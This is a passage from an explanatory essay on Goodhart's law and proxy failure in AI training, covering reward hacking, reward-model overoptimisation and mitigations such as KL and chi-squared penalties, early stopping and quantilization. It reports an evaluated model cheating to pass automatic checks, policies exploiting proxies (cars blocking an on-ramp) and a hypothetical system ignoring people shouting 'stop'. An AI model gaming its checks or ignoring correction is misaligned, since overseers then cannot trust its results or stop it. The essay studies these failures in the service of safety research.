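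The result is much worse in Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example. The goal is never below zero and averages 1, but candidates with a low goal tend to have much larger errors, so a very high score nearly always means a very low goal. For one choice of settings, candidates who pass a cut-off of 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. This is far worse than choosing at random, a result that independent errors could never produce. Making the tail of the errors somewhat lighter in this example makes the goal fall even faster, because a large error then requires an even lower goal. The tail of the errors alone can therefore be misleading.

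El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the average goal value of the selected candidates falls towards minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every goal value, but their tail is heaviest for the worst candidates.

Both examples are artificial, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated something closer to a real product. A service recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already recommended. The measure of satisfaction gives the user's original tastes ten times too much weight, so it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the service, the measure and the user's actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 for actual satisfaction, while the version that looked best by the measure scored 986, less than 2% of that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard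 this as compelling evidence about real services, but somebody who tests a service on past data can easily make the same mistake of overlooking how the service will change its users.

### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law under the name Goodhart's Curse. Suppose designers give a powerful AI system a proxy U for their true values V. U may be right on average, but a system that looks for the highest U will tend to find options where U is higher than V. This can happen even if the system isn't hostile. A more capable system searches more options, so it is likely to find larger errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest-rated of 1,000 equally good options is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9.

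Finding larger errors doesn't by itself make the chosen option worse than the others. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with pointing this out for the case where U and V are normally distributed and positively correlated. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. Later work on tails and dependence fills part of this gap.

His own example is a system that learns to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. Filling space with microscopic smiley faces might produce the most smiles, but it wouldn't make anybody happier. Making people as happy as possible would also produce more smiles than usual, so it would get a fairly high score, but not the highest. Similarly, the faulty machine's scores of 3 were mostly genuine, but its scores of 5 were not.

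### Whether a Bayesian correction is enough

High scores are often too high, but applying Smith and Winkler's correction and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean works when the prior and the noise variances are right. The corrected estimates are then not too high on average, and no other rule does better on average with the same information. Demski (2019) wrote in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* that he had once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the one that comes from noise, but had since changed his mind.

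His main objection is that the prior may be wrong. For example, if the charity that compared a rough guess with a careful trial believed that the guess had a noise variance of 1 instead of 9, it would correct the score of 10 to 5 and choose the worse project. Arbital adds that a search over many options tends to find those whose noise somebody has underestimated, so the errors that people didn't expect remain after the correction.

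Demski thinks calibration would help more. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, the options estimated at 5 turn out to be worth 5 on average. A firm that runs hundreds of similar experiments can check this and adjust its estimates. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a correction for selected estimates, using a model in which the prior variance can differ between effects. But a track record provides little evidence about scores higher than any seen before, which are the scores a strong optimiser produces.

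Many guarantees about Bayesian learning also require that at least one of the hypotheses is true. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent can't meet this requirement if it is part of the world it is trying to understand. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete and accurate model of it.

A system could instead consider many possible versions of what people want and maximise the average score, weighted by probability. Demski objects that the chosen option may score badly on the true version even if that version is on the list. Suppose the true version has a probability of 0.4 and a false one has 0.6, and options are scored from 0 to 100 on each. An option that scores 0 on the true version and 100 on the false one averages 60, which beats a compromise that scores 55 on both. Demski argues that the true version is guaranteed some consideration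 only if its probability is above one half.

Demski was answering Stuart Armstrong's defence of the Bayesian approach. Armstrong replied that this assumes value falls in proportion to what people lose. If losing something essential were a disaster that scored −200 instead of 0 on the true version, the first option would average −20 and the compromise would win. Designers could build in the knowledge that human values are fragile in this way. Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed but wasn't sure this was the right one. He thought it might help that all the likely versions would have been learned from the same evidence and so would have much in common.

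A system's uncertainty may also disappear while the mistake remains. In another of Arbital's examples, designers wrongly define human values in terms of facts about the human brain. The system is never uncertain about the definition itself, only about how to apply it. While it knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence and stays cautious. Later, it scans a brain in detail and works out that, by the definition, people most want heroin. It is now certain what the definition implies, so it has no reason to respond when people shout "stop".

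Demski concludes that representing uncertainty justifies only limited optimisation, and that the limit is lower when less is known about the true objective. He finds quantilization promising because it limits optimisation by choosing at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest.

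## How a proxy objective reverses the ranking of an AI system's policies

Training an AI system changes its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Training that rewards a proxy moves the system towards policies that score higher on that proxy. This does harm when the new policy scores lower than the old one on the true objective.

### Hackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and three co-authors call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition. Suppose a system can give answer A, B or C, and the proxy is wrong only about how good B is.

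| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 10 | 10 |
| Always give B | 6 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 5 | 5 |
| Always give C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three answers correctly, but it ranks the coin toss above B, even though B is better by the true objective. B is as good as a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C under the true objective, but only as good as a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C under the proxy. The two objectives therefore rank B differently against any policy that gives A between 40% and 60% of the time and C otherwise. This difference disappears only if the proxy assigns B a value of exactly 6.

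Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. When all such policies are available, a proxy avoids every reversal only if it ranks them exactly as the true objective does, except in the trivial case where either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score, which leaves no ranking to reverse.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. In the example, a system that maximised the proxy would always give A, which is also the best policy by the true objective. If the system had to give the same answer every time, no pair would be reversed. To predict whether a hackable proxy will do harm, we need to know which policies training is likely to reach.

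### A rare answer that the proxy overrates

In one simple case, training leads to the worst policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a language model that gives one of three answers to a prompt. The true objective is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy gives 60% of its weight to that probability and 40% to a spurious feature that people rewarded in the training data but that has no value in use.

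| Answer | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Overrated | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The developers maximise the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The policy that does this best gives each answer a probability proportional to

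probability before training × exp(reward ÷ λ)

A smaller λ weakens the penalty and so increases optimisation pressure. Gans gives the acceptability before training and in the limit, and the values in between follow from the formula.

| λ | Good answer | Middling answer | Overrated answer | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
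| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as λ approaches 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces the middling answer with the good one, because the good one's proxy score is much higher. The overrated answer scores only 0.02 more than the good one, so light training hardly favours it over the good one. Once the middling answer is gone, further training can raise the proxy score only by replacing the good answer with the overrated one.

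The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, but acceptability peaks when λ is about 0.035. Below that value, the proxy ranks harder training above lighter training, the reverse of the true objective's ranking. The model becomes worse than it was before training only when λ falls below about 0.008.

The averaging formula for worth applies here too. Before training, 51% of the model's answers score above 0.6 on the proxy, and their average acceptability is 0.88. When λ is 0.005, almost every answer scores above 0.6, and the average acceptability of these answers falls to 0.55. A high-scoring answer is now worse on average than the middling answer, which scores only 0.48 but has an acceptability of 0.6. Each answer is as acceptable as before, so a high score has lost value only as evidence of acceptability. But users are also worse off, because the model now gives them the overrated answer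 most of the time.

Checking the proxy on the original model's answers wouldn't have revealed much, because the overrated answer is so rare among them that proxy reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the proxy. If acceptability made up 62% of it instead of 60%, the good answer would score 0.634 and the overrated one 0.628, and strong optimisation would lead to the good answer every time. The proxy would still be hackable, since it would rank the overrated answer above the middling one.

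*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can lead a system to the worst outcome by misvaluing that outcome alone. In the paper's example, a system controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. The people in charge value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A proxy with the same values for the first three but a value of 1 for the crash will make the system choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so a proxy could be right about 99.9% of them and still give a disaster the highest value.

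If people regard several settings as perfect, a proxy has to assign wrong values to all of them and one more before it is sure to lead to the worst outcome. But for worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists, no matter how closely and how often it has to agree with the true objective. Their proof adds a thin spike of proxy value at the worst possible state. They concede that such a proxy isn't particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

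### When the objective changes after training

A proxy that was right during training can also become wrong later. Gans proves that if the reward matches acceptability exactly, training with a KL penalty never lowers average acceptability, whatever the value of λ. But developers usually combine several criteria into one reward, and users may want those criteria balanced differently.

Suppose a model can give a frank answer, a balanced one or a guarded one. The developers weight helpfulness at 0.8 and caution at 0.2. A hospital later uses the model and reverses those weights.

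| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Value to the developers | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Guarded | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Strong training makes the model give the frank answer nearly every time, which is worth 0.42 to the hospital. An untrained model that gave all three answers equally often would be worth 0.63. Gans calls this kind of loss a "capability tax" and suggests keeping a model that can still give varied answers, then selecting among them once the objective is known. With perfect selection, the hospital would get 0.78.

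That comparison is idealised because it assumes that the system already has all the answers and can score them correctly by the hospital's standard. Gans acknowledges that producing many answers takes time and computing power, and that training on one set of preferences can be better when selection takes too much of either. A selector that uses a faulty score would also bring back the problem of the overrated answer.

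### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

The overrated answer was a rare error in an otherwise useful proxy. A proxy that measures everything it includes accurately can still do harm through what it leaves out, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. That example is based on a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021).

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the example caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality.

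Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, and that no attribute can fall below zero. If the system treats the two attributes in each pair equally, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
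| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first uses spare resources, which improves the service without making anything else worse. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which also improves the service for a while. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5. When the proxy reaches 14, true value has fallen back to its starting level of 16, and raising the proxy by another 1% lowers true value to 14.1.

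Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point through an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much true value it adds for a given use of resources. With these numbers, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1 ÷ 2s. Sensitivity starts at 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for the other two attributes, so shifting resources towards the proxy increases true value. At level 5 the sensitivities are equal, and each further shift reduces true value.

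The choice of attributes in the proxy therefore matters. If the designers had measured diversity and well-being instead, true value would have risen only to about 17.6 while spare resources lasted, and then fallen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes always raises true value at first, if the system wastes nothing and doesn't move too far. But both pairs lead to the same final value of 14.1.

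They also prove that, under two conditions, maximising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes true value below any given level. The first condition is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Neth objects that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because the omitted attributes may have a lower limit. In the recommendation example, true value can't end up below 14.1, so a service that started at 12 would still gain from maximising the proxy. They are too strong because they exclude any scale of value with a lower limit, and a proxy can fail on such a scale too.

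Neth therefore prefers weaker conditions that are easier to defend. Besides Actual Balance, which compares the outcome with the present, he proposes Minimal Balance, which requires every best achievable state to keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best result, though it may still improve on the present. Neth measures the loss from maximising the proxy against both the best state (5.9 in the example) and the start (1.9). Discovering the true objective and maximising that instead would be worth a sacrifice of up to 5.9.

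The true objective is often too complex to write down. Neth presents this as a dilemma for applying decision theory. A utility function that includes everything people care about is too complicated to use, and one that is simple enough to use is open to proxy failure. He finds proxy failure especially worrying in AI systems, partly because developers may deploy them on a very large scale, but he doesn't conclude that people should stop using proxies.

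### Attributes that the proxy weighs wrongly

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy solves the problem only if the proxy also weights them correctly. Neth had noted that the model covers only proxies that omit attributes, and that a proxy might instead include every attribute but give them the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues study this second case. Their "tradeoff proxies", like the true objective, rise whenever any attribute that people care about rises, so the two can rank a pair of states differently only when one state is better in some respects and worse in others.

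In one of their examples, the true objective is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. How much harm comes from optimizing the proxy depends on which values of a and b are possible. The table compares two resource limits.

| Limit | State that the proxy chooses | True value there | Best possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b is at most 10 | a = 0, b = 10 | 10 | 20 |
| a² + b² is at most 100 | a = 4.5, b = 8.9 | 17.9 | 22.4 |

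If the world started with 5 of each attribute, its true value would be 15. Maximising the proxy would make things worse under the first limit and better under the second. Under the first limit, giving up one unit of a always adds one unit of b, so maximising the proxy removes all of a. Under the second, each additional unit of b requires giving up more of a than the last, so maximising the proxy leaves some of a.

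Other tradeoff proxies can be worse than this one. Cross and colleagues prove that for every Pareto-optimal state, where no attribute can rise without another falling, some tradeoff proxy leads to it. The worst tradeoff proxy therefore leads to the Pareto-optimal state that people like least. Cross and colleagues imagine a system that runs a restaurant, whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on each. The system may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice customer satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

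Including an attribute in the proxy therefore matters less than it seems. Omitting an attribute is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, and a weight just above zero can lead to nearly the same outcome. But optimizing a proxy that includes every attribute does rule out some outcomes. The restaurant would never serve fewer meals and satisfy its customers less if it could do better on both. A tradeoff proxy can produce the worst possible state only if that state is also Pareto-optimal, which requires the range of possible states to have an unusual shape. Cross and colleagues describe this as possible but "not terribly natural".

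Their theorems, like the one about hackability, prove that bad proxies exist, but not that they are likely. To estimate the likelihood, we would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest that training may favour simple ones, but point out that the probability of any given proxy would then depend on how simplicity is defined.

### Measuring overoptimisation

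Researchers can measure how true performance rises and falls only if they know the true objective, and nobody can write down what people want from a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then declined. Overoptimisation is this later stage, in which the proxy score rises while true performance falls.

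Gao and his co-authors also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution, and a system learns about them only by comparing pairs. Its average gain over the original policy is then at most

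σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. The logarithm is natural.

Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01 and M is 10,000. The logarithm is then 5.3, so the gain can't exceed about 3.3 however large K becomes. A hundred times as much data would raise this limit only to about 4.5. Preference data therefore has sharply diminishing returns, and letting K grow well beyond the logarithm adds risk and is unlikely to help.

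The formula explains why true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy to show that systems can come close to the ceiling. This proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Optimising it harder never reduces the average true reward, much as a correct Bayesian adjustment removes the optimizer's curse. The decline in experiments must therefore come from errors that a real reward model makes and this ideal one doesn't.

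Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts, had another language model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy was trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. In best-of-N selection, the proxy picks the response it rates highest out of N, so a larger N means more optimisation pressure. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any N.

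If the theory is right, this peak should rise with √log M. For the smallest proxy, a curve of that form accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted responses with the exponential formula from the three-answer example instead of selecting the best of N.

The evidence for this exact form is weaker than those figures suggest. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the researchers' statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from the √log M curve. The 97% to 99% fit reported in their summary holds only when the gold model's preferences contain no noise. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to 94.7–96.3%, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The law held up better with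 the larger proxies, where √log M fit better than log M in every setting.

The improvement may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons, because the two increased together. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so a proxy trained on 600 comparisons had data from only two prompts, while one trained on 300,000 had data from a thousand.

The fitted curves also describe the height of the peak, not how far true reward falls after it. A developer can therefore use them to judge how much improvement a dataset will support, but not whether optimising too hard would leave the model worse than before training. The gold model is also only a proxy for human judgement. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

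### What a recorded success is worth

Evaluations of AI systems also rely on proxies. A test records a success when a system's work passes an automatic check, and the system may pass by doing the task or by cheating. METR, which evaluates AI systems, summarises such results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

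The longest horizon is at least 24 times the shortest, even though the model behaves the same way in each case. A difference that large could easily change how two systems compare. Suppose systems X and Y each attempt 100 tasks. X completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30, while Y completes 50 honestly and fails 50.

| Treatment of cheated attempts | X's success rate | Y's success rate |
|---|---|---|
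| Count them as successes | 70% | 50% |
| Leave them out | 57% | 50% |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 50% |

X is ahead in the first two rows and behind in the third. The right way to treat cheated attempts depends on the question. Counting them as failures shows how often X delivers honest work, but may understate its ability, since it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving them out assumes that X would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on the hardest ones.

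Suppose honest work is worth 10 to a user and an open failure is worth 0, but she loses 20 whenever she relies on work that only appeared to pass. If she can't tell the two kinds of success apart, X's 70 recorded successes are worth an average of (40 × 10 − 30 × 20) ÷ 70, or about −2.9 each. A recorded success from X is then worse for her on average than a recorded failure. With these values, that happens whenever more than a third of the recorded successes come from cheating.

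METR's three figures show that a recorded success by GPT-5.6 Sol was weak evidence of completed work until somebody had checked how the model achieved it. They don't show what that share was for the model, how much harm a cheated result would have done outside a test, or whether training for high scores caused the cheating.

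## Limiting optimisation before the ranking reverses

In the example with a good, a middling and an overrated answer, training first made a model's answers more acceptable, and harder training then made them worse than before. A developer who stopped at the peak would have kept the whole gain. But the proxy reward rises throughout training, so the developer needs other information to tell when to stop.

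### Early stopping and overfitting

Machine learning has a standard remedy for overfitting, a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains a program to tell cats from dogs with 1,000 labelled photographs. At first it learns to recognise features such as ears and muzzles, and gets better at classifying photographs it has never seen. Later it starts to memorise incidental details of the training photographs, such as a sofa behind several of the cats. It then gets worse at classifying new photographs while still improving on the old ones. Developers therefore set some labelled photographs aside, test the program on them during training, and stop training when its results on them begin to decline.

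This works because the labels on the reserved photographs are correct, so the test measures something close to the true objective. The method fails if the same faulty judge marks both sets. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that testing on new inputs can reveal memorisation but not a scoring mistake that the judge makes everywhere. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

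More data also helps less here than it does with overfitting, because more verdicts from a biased judge would only teach the system the bias more exactly. With overfitting, another 10,000 correctly labelled photographs would make the sofa unimportant.

### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a rule for limiting optimisation that doesn't require measuring the true objective during training. They describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible sets of frequencies form a shape with flat sides. Every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space containing this shape, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns.

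Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the true objective's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true objective rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and has to turn and follow it. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true objective's, the true objective starts to fall.

The same thing happens in the earlier example, where the true objective is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a + b can't exceed 10. Suppose the system starts with a and b both equal to 2.

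| Stage | a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| System reaches the limit | 4 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Until the system reaches the limit, the proxy gains about 2.24 for each unit of distance. Along the limit it gains only 0.71. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as the warning, and stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × unobstructed rate of gain

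Here θ is the largest angle the developer thinks could separate the proxy from the true objective. The actual angle in the example is about 37 degrees, which gives a threshold of 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. Since 0.71 is below this threshold, the system stops at the limit, where the true value is 14. This is the best point on its path, but the best possible state has 10 of a and a true value of 20.

The guarantee holds only if θ is not underestimated. A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.39 and let the system go on to the last row. Overestimating θ is safer, because it only makes the system stop too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or, for a learned reward, from the amount of training data. In large environments, the visit frequencies are also hard to estimate.

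Even a correct θ can make the system stop too early, because the rule guards against a loss under every possible true objective within that angle. If people in the example cared only about b, which is about 27 degrees from the proxy, the system would still stop at the limit with 6 of b when it could have reached 10.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated rewards in simulated grids, trees and other small environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the rule prevented every such fall. On average, however, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. Stopping early could not have helped in the other experiments, where true reward did not fall. The researchers therefore recommend the rule when avoiding a fall is essential. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% is not an estimate of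 how often real systems have this problem.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

A developer may worry less about missing the peak than about ending up worse off than before. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a proxy correlated if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

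In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate traffic. The true objective was short journey times and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Training on the proxy taught the cars to block a motorway's on-ramp, which sped up traffic on the motorway but stopped the cars behind them on the ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so nothing in ordinary traffic had shown that the proxy would fail.

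Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how the true reward changes:

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved:

χ² = Σ P(x)² ÷ Q(x) − 1

where Q(x) is how often the base policy visits a given state and takes a given action there, and P(x) is how often the new policy does.

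Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. A proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If the policy moves further, so that χ² is 4, the proxy must gain more than 1.2 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement. Training may not find a policy with a positive guarantee, but if it does, the true reward must have risen. To know r, somebody has to judge the true reward of a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but not of the strange behaviour that optimisation might produce.

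Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence instead, which penalises increases in rare behaviour less than χ² does. Suppose the base policy does something once in a million times and the new policy does it once in a hundred. This adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and 100 to χ². The difference matters most when a proxy has heavy-tailed errors, because a KL penalty can then fail completely. But Wahi shows that if all errors lie within a range of width M, a KL divergence of d can change the proxy's average overestimate by at most M × √(d ÷ 2). If M is 1, this limit is 0.1 when d is 0.02. When d is 2, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because the average can't change by more than M anyway.

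Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for penalising changes in both the states a policy visits and the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this penalty is equivalent to one on actions alone. The two differ when a system takes many steps, as agents that use tools do.

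The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
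| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did harm in all five environments. Training with the χ² penalty on states and actions gave better results than the base policy in every environment. It recovered most of the gain from training on the true reward for diabetes, but only about a tenth for pandemic policy.

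The evidence for penalising changes in visited states is stronger than the evidence for using χ². A KL penalty on visited states scored −10.24 in the pandemic simulation, better than any χ² penalty, and the chatbot's two scores differ by less than the variation between runs. The researchers report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually couldn't identify. However, the χ² penalties and those on visited states worked well over a wider range of strengths, so choosing the exact strength may matter less. Penalties on visited states are harder to apply because the researchers had to train a second network to estimate how much the visited states had changed.

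### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor's quantilization also relies on a trusted base, but selects from it instead of penalising distance from it. The base might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely each one is. A quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes the result in its announcement *New paper* (2015) as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

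Its guarantee takes only two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. Actions below the cut-off get a probability of zero, and those above it have theirs divided by q, so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than D(a) ÷ q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost of the action, which the proxy leaves out and which is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

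The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base's expected cost, even if nobody knows which actions are costly.

Suppose a person's plans have benefits spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the proxy measures these benefits correctly. One plan in a thousand also does a hidden harm of 1,000, so a plan drawn at random from the base has an expected harm of 1.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average benefit | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed value |
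|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 | −900 |

The guaranteed value peaks when q is about 0.14. The last row matches the worst case of full optimisation, since all the chosen plans might be the costly ones. The designer needs an upper estimate of the base's expected cost to pick q well. If the expected cost were 10 instead of 1, keeping a tenth of the plans would guarantee a value of only −5.

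According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the proxy. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined what happens when the hidden effects can also be good. Suppose half of the base's plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects average to zero, but if the harmful plans score higher on the proxy, a quantilizer that keeps the top half always loses 1,000. Since the hidden effects could be any size, so could the loss, and only copying the base is safe. If the hidden harms have a limit but the benefits don't, either copying the base or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilization.

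Carey tested quantilizers that learned from recorded human play in three simulated tasks. The proxies were moving right for a car that had to climb out of a valley, leaning forward for a hopping robot, and the game score for video pinball, where players could exploit a trick that the designer didn't want. Full optimisation exploited the proxy in all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than simply copying people in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying with the car and in pinball, the one task where the theory offers a guarantee. One reason may be that selecting only some of the recorded play leaves less to learn from, since a tenth of the 380 pinball games is only 38.

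Quantilization also gives weaker protection over a series of decisions. If q is 0.1, each choice can be ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a sequence of three choices can be 1,000 times as likely. A designer can avoid this by treating a whole sequence as one action, but then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming independent costs, and shows that finding the best policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Training a system to behave this way may still be difficult. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI called it an open problem.

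The method also needs a base that often succeeds. If only one plan in a thousand works, keeping the top tenth still means failing 99 times in 100.

### Satisficing and concave objectives

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, for example one that scores above a threshold. This removes the pressure to find the highest score, but it doesn't determine which acceptable option the system will choose. In the three-answer example, the good answer and the overrated one both pass a threshold of 0.6 on the proxy, so a satisficer could give the overrated answer every time. A quantilizer that kept the top half of the original model's answers would give the overrated answer only 4% of the time, because the original model rarely gave it.

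MIRI raises a more serious version of the problem, in which a satisficer might build a maximiser because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if its base distribution assigns very little probability to building a maximiser.

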